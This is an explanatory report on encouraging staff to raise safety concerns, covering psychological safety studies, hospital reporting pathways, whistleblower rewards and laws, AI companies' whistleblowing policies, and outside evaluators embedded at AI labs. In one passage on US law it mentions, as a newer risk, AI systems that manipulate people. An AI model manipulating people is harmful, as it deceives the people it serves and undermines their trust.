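Most of this evidence is self-reported. All 217 studies in *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* measured psychological safety this way. In surveys taken at a single time, speaking up could also be the cause of feeling safe, since people who get a good response when they speak up will feel safer afterwards. Some studies reduce these problems. In *Psychological Safety in Ghana*, Opoku, Choi and Kang (2019) surveyed 207 pairs of employees and supervisors at different times, and found that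 psychological safety partly explained why employees on good terms with their supervisors spoke up more. But a third factor, such as a fair employer, could still make employees both feel safer and speak up more.

Feeling safe to raise a problem does not by itself get it solved, so Bahadurzada, Kerrissey and Edmondson (2024), in *Speaking Up and Taking Action*, measured both psychological safety and "joint problem-solving orientation", the sense that problems are shared and that colleagues will help fix them. They analysed 2019 and 2021 surveys of 14,943 patient-facing staff at a large American health system. Staff with more psychological safety saw more improvement in patient safety, and the link was stronger where joint problem-solving orientation was also high.

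In the decision rule used earlier, psychological safety reduces what a person stands to lose by speaking up, while joint problem-solving raises r, the chance that speaking up prevents harm. The study supports this only indirectly, because it measured whether staff believed that safety was improving, not how often they spoke up or whether fewer patients came to harm. It also excluded staff who had left by 2021, who may have included the most frustrated.

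### Support after incidents

Support for staff after an error or a distressing case is meant to help them recover, and there is modest evidence that it does. Because burnout predicts some later silence, this support could also keep staff willing to speak up, but there is almost no evidence that it does.

In peer support programmes, trained colleagues talk privately with staff after a serious incident. Albert Wu, who introduced the term "second victim", helped set one up at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Evaluations mostly record how many staff used a programme and whether they found it helpful. Peer supporters usually promise confidentiality, so what they learn about the cause of an accident may not reach anyone else unless staff also report it.

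"Debriefing" can mean two different things. In psychological debriefing, a counsellor asks someone to relive a traumatic event soon afterwards. A 2002 Cochrane review led by Suzanna Rose found that a single session did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder. In one trial with burns patients, 26% of those who had a session had the disorder 13 months later, compared with 9% of the others. Few of the trials involved professionals who had made a mistake, but the results are still a good reason for hospitals not to make such sessions compulsory.

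In a team debriefing, people review what happened and what they would change. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples in 2013 and found that these reviews improved performance, with a standardised difference of 0.67. They did not measure whether people later spoke up. How the leader runs the debriefing probably matters. In a simulation study that O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe, anaesthesia teams felt less psychologically safe when the leader judged their performance negatively.

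Schwartz Rounds are regular meetings in which a few staff describe the emotional side of their work and others respond. Jill Maben and colleagues evaluated them in Britain and reported in 2018 that the share of staff with poor psychological wellbeing fell from 25% to 12% among regular attenders, but only from 37% to 34% among those who did not attend. People chose whether to attend, and the attenders had better wellbeing to begin with, so the meetings may not have caused the whole difference. The meetings are not meant to solve practical problems, so they can give only limited help to someone distressed by a continuing danger.

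Programmes for moral distress include ethics education, group discussion and resilience training. A 2021 review by Georgina Morley and colleagues found mostly small studies with mixed results. The University of Virginia's health system also offers a consultation service that brings the staff involved together to work out what is stopping them from doing what they think is right, and what they could change. Such a service could lead directly to escalation, but no controlled study has tested whether it does.

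### Training people while leaving the causes in place

Training can increase the number of concerns staff raise without increasing the share that managers act on. Suppose staff on a ward raise ten concerns a month and managers act on one. If training doubles the number of concerns and managers still act on one in ten, the ward solves one more problem a month, but managers ignore 18 concerns instead of nine. Some staff will conclude, with good evidence, that speaking up is futile.

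Local leaders can also block a programme that seems well designed. In one American project, 25 medical practices set up meetings where staff could raise problems. The project failed in seven because a doctor or practice manager refused to give up control of the agenda or suppressed criticism, and staff stopped trying. Elsewhere, nurses and anaesthesiologists said a new surgical checklist helped them speak up, but teams used it only when the surgeon approved.

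Training may also hide how unequal the risks of speaking up are. One social work student pointed out that, as a young woman from a racial minority, "a difficult conversation is just different for me". A compulsory exercise required some American medical students to speak up about a problem during their hospital placements. All did so, but 86% found it difficult and 12 students reported negative reactions. Jones and colleagues criticise the study for including too little detail about how the school protected the students.

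Training seems to work better when combined with other measures. Monshi, Jalal and colleagues (2026), in *Educational Interventions Affecting Medication Error Reporting by Healthcare Professionals*, found this for hospital education about reporting errors. An American programme that included workshops and online resources markedly improved the culture at six of its ten hospitals, but not at the other four, where staff still feared getting into trouble. Death rates also fell further at the six, although better-run hospitals may have been more likely to improve both their culture and their death rates.

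## Do formal channels, outside reviewers and legal protection help?

A pharmacist who has learnt to challenge a doctor still needs someone to turn to when the doctor won't change the prescription. Hospitals and companies set up hotlines, escalation procedures and independent reviewers for such cases, and some laws protect people who report concerns, or even pay them.

### What each measure changes

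Under the decision rule used earlier, speaking up is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above (C + F) / (r·H + F), which is 25% with the earlier values (C = 5, F = 10, r = 0.5, H = 100). A financial reward adds one term. If people receive it only when their concern proves right, and it is then worth R to them on average, the threshold becomes:

(C + F) / (r·H + R + F)

The invented figures below show how four measures could lower the threshold.

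| Measure | What changes | Threshold before | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reporting | Colleagues don't know who spoke, so C falls from 5 to 2 and F from 10 to 4 | 25% | 11% |
| Feedback on earlier reports | Staff learn that reports lead to action, so their estimate of r rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| A recipient independent of the manager involved | The manager can't bury the report, so r rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | 75% | 30% |
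| A reward | R rises from 0 to 40 for someone whose career is at risk (C = 40) | 83% | 50% |

Anonymity can prevent investigators from questioning the person who made the report. In that case, r might fall from 0.5 to 0.3, which would raise the threshold from 11% to 18%. Some hotlines reduce this problem by passing messages in both directions without revealing the person's name. In a team of three, however, the details of the report may be enough to identify who made it.

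American aviation combines several of these measures. Pilots can report mistakes, including their own, to NASA instead of the FAA, which can punish them. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

### Reporting systems in hospitals

At one American hospital, nurses and pharmacists warned a cardiologist that a patient's heart tracing made the drug dofetilide dangerous. The cardiologist insisted on it, and the patient developed a life-threatening heart rhythm. A review concluded that the root cause was that nurses had no clear way to take their concern further in time. The hospital responded by creating an escalation pathway, a list of names and phone numbers that staff could call immediately.

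In *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway*, Sur, Besa and colleagues (2025) surveyed the hospital's nursing staff about a year or more after the pathway began. Of the 128 respondents, 89 had at some point worried that a clinician's actions could harm a patient. More than half of these had hesitated because they didn't know whom to contact beyond that clinician and their own supervisor. Staff with over eight years at the hospital had the same difficulty.

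About a quarter of respondents said they had used the pathway, but 47% were unsure how to use it. The copies posted at nursing stations did not include the phone numbers, so a nurse had to get them from a supervisor. Only about 9% of the staff answered the survey. The results are better evidence that staff needed a pathway than that this one worked, because Sur and colleagues did not measure how often staff used the pathway or whether it protected patients.

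A larger study, *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), looked at formal reports made after an event. It surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses at a Chinese hospital. In the previous year, 1,551 of them had seen a near miss, an event that could have harmed a patient but didn't. Only 31% of those nurses had formally reported one.

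Nurses who rated the reporting system one standard deviation higher had 2.19 times the odds of having reported. If a nurse had a 31% chance of reporting, a nurse who rated the system that much higher would have a chance of about half. Nurses who saw more barriers, such as blame or damage to working relationships, were less likely to have reported. After the researchers allowed for these factors, they found no clear link between how comfortable nurses felt about speaking up and whether they had reported.

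The rating covered whether nurses knew how to report, found it easy, received feedback and thought reporting prevented harm. The direction of cause is uncertain because nurses get feedback on reports only if they make them, so reporting may have improved their opinion of the system. The link remained without the feedback question, but this only partly solves the problem because filling in the form once also teaches a nurse how to do it.

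### Hotlines and rewards

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American companies and found that companies with more reports later had fewer serious lawsuits and smaller fines. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with about 7% fewer lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over three years, so a quiet hotline may not mean that little is wrong. Hotlines may reduce lawsuits by helping managers fix problems early, but the link may also exist because well-run companies have both more trusting employees and fewer lawsuits.

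The causal evidence on rewards is stronger. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money it recovers. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos compared parts of the country where court rulings had changed whistleblowers' financial incentives with parts where they hadn't. Stronger incentives led to more whistleblower lawsuits. The government also investigated the cases for longer, and a larger share ended in settlements, so the extra lawsuits were probably not just speculative claims.

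Rewards for whistleblowers suit fraud cases better than safety cases. When a researcher's warning prevents an accident, the government has no money to recover and share with them. A reward that grows with the damage also gives people a reason to delay reporting.

Reducing the cost of losing a job may do more to encourage people to raise safety concerns. In another study, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees made more complaints to federal workplace safety inspectors when unemployment benefits became more generous. These benefits would make little difference to an AI researcher who could lose $1 million in shares, but a contract that let dismissed staff keep their shares might have a similar effect.

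### Procedures for disagreement

Staff sometimes disagree with a decision about risk even though nobody has broken a rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for such disputes among its employees. An employee files a "differing professional opinion", and a panel reviews it. Nobody on the panel worked on the original decision, and the employee can suggest candidates for one of the seats. A senior official then gives a written decision, which the employee can appeal.

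Michael Peck, formerly the commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that Diablo Canyon should shut down until its operator showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed and the commission rejected his appeal in 2014, but Peck received written reasons that other experts could examine. There appears to be no controlled evidence on whether the procedure makes staff more willing to object or protects their careers when they do.

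### What AI companies promise

OpenAI first published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. In the new version, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes misconduct from "AI safety concerns", which include any good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers or society. Employees and contractors can report either kind to the compliance team or through an anonymous hotline.

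OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, investigate it and give an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can refer the matter to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee, but under the policy the review is "not considered a formal investigation".

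Such a review could have corrected one failure before the Challenger launch, when NASA's most senior officials did not know how many engineers objected. It would help less when a well-informed executive puts the schedule first, because the compliance team could conclude that the right person had made the decision.

The two categories also overlap. OpenAI classes intentional breaches of its safety policies as misconduct, but lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, as a safety concern. An employee who sees a broken safety commitment may therefore not know whether to expect an investigation.

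In a preliminary assessment, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. It found that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. The policy still offered no way to appeal, little detail on how independent the compliance team is, and no clear legal right to the protection it promises. It also did not commit OpenAI to publishing figures on how well the system works.

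Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing severe risks, while unpublished policies cover other misconduct. AIWI welcomed Anthropic's commitment to monitor and review the system, which no other frontier company had made publicly.

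| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles reports | The compliance team, for safety concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report is about that officer |
| Concerns covered | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| Anonymous reporting | Yes, with messages in both directions | Yes, through the outside provider NAVEX |
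| Retaliation | Forbidden, including subtle forms such as isolating someone | Forbidden for reports of RSP breaches |

When Anthropic published the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, a company founder. Kaplan could act on a report quickly, but some staff might doubt that a founder would judge it independently. An update posted in March 2026 added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. That could help people who are unsure, since they no longer have to make an accusation to find out.

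Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their full policies by January 2026, according to AIWI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy that was not public. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored company policies on criteria marked out of 10. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. These scores predate Anthropic's publication of its policy and OpenAI's revision of its own. Google had the highest average, but AIWI cites a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies that ranked Google's system among the bottom three, so ratings of written policies depend heavily on the criteria.

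### What the law covers

Staff also need legal protection because they may not be able to enforce a company's promises in court. The main laws differ in whom they protect and whether they cover conduct that is dangerous but legal.

| Law | Who it covers | Does lawful but dangerous conduct count? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Generally not | In force |
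| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the most serious safety risks | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's labour law | Current and former employees and some contractors | Yes, if it poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others | Usually only if it may also breach EU law | Has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
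| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Yes | Not passed |

SB 53 also protects these employees when they report breaches of its own requirements. If they report a danger that breaks no rule, they are protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy does not promise monthly updates, although OpenAI may provide them in practice.

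Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes to SB 53 narrowed who is eligible for protection and weakened the law's safeguards. An engineer who builds models and discovers a danger by chance may not qualify, nor may a contractor who tests models for a few weeks. Even a safety researcher might hesitate, unsure whether a flaw could really kill 50 people.

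The EU directive, adopted in 2019, covers far more people but mainly helps those working in Europe. It lets staff go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report led to no action or the public is in imminent danger. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the EU also opened a secure tool in November 2025 for reporting breaches of its AI Act. The Act requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may break the law.

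The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear, for example, whether the law would have protected an employee who warned the government before OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, without requiring a catastrophe. But that wording may still leave gaps. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst quoted by Transformer, doubts that rules written around public health would clearly cover newer risks such as AI systems that manipulate people.

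Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It offers no financial rewards and was still pending in November. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not finished the defence bill by mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If neither passes before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections in the next one.

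*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three broader bills that would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would protect whistleblowers but override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting.

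### Why legal protection is hard to use

Employers can usually give another reason for punishing a critic. The law can partly correct for this by shifting some of the burden of proof to the employer. Under SB 53, an employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. In the EU, once an employee shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, courts presume retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

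These rules still leave the employee without a job while the case continues. They also do little about milder retaliation, such as leaving someone out of meetings, which is harder to document.

The choice of channel also matters. According to AIWI, three-quarters of successful whistleblowers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of people in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. Reporting internally first would carry about six times the risk of retaliation if both figures described the same group, but they come from different groups. An employer can't easily punish someone who goes straight to a regulator anonymously.

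AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern. One reason is a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial law, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Someone who reports a securities violation to their own company first could have less protection than someone who goes directly to the SEC.

Beri and Baker used their 30 whistleblower cases to advise on a government office for AI whistleblowers. Given the obstacles those whistleblowers faced, an office that protects people's identities and visibly acts on reports is sensible. But we can't conclude from these cases that such an office would lead more people to report, because the sample has no comparison group.

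### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to six staff from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

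METR has shown that an embedded evaluator can criticise its host. In November it said that a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But outsiders could not fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A detailed account of a training method could help a competitor or a hostile government, and a description of a security flaw could help an attacker. When it announced its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) said that it still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, because its technology affects national security. But a company could give the same reasons for hiding something embarrassing. As a safeguard, an independent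 person could read the full report and state publicly whether the redactions change its conclusions.

Who chooses the evaluators also matters. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has had the power to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports. Outside scrutiny is also becoming less voluntary. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

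An evaluator who works alongside staff could hear about a problem in an ordinary conversation, before anyone decides to file a report. But staff may not be free to speak. OpenAI's policy always allows them to report to an outside authority, but it defines this as a government body, which METR is not. The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. If Korbak's account of his dismissal is right, even staff whose job includes talking to METR are at risk.

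Legal protection for such conversations is also doubtful. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a private evaluator. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a rule allowing staff to take any safety concern to an evaluator in confidence.

A clear rule would need to specify which subjects staff may discuss, through which channels, and whether managers can find out who spoke. It would also need to cover redactions, because a manager who checks a draft report might recognise a detail that only two people knew. Anthropic's draft bill would also require evaluators to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. An employee's warning could then reach the government through an evaluator.
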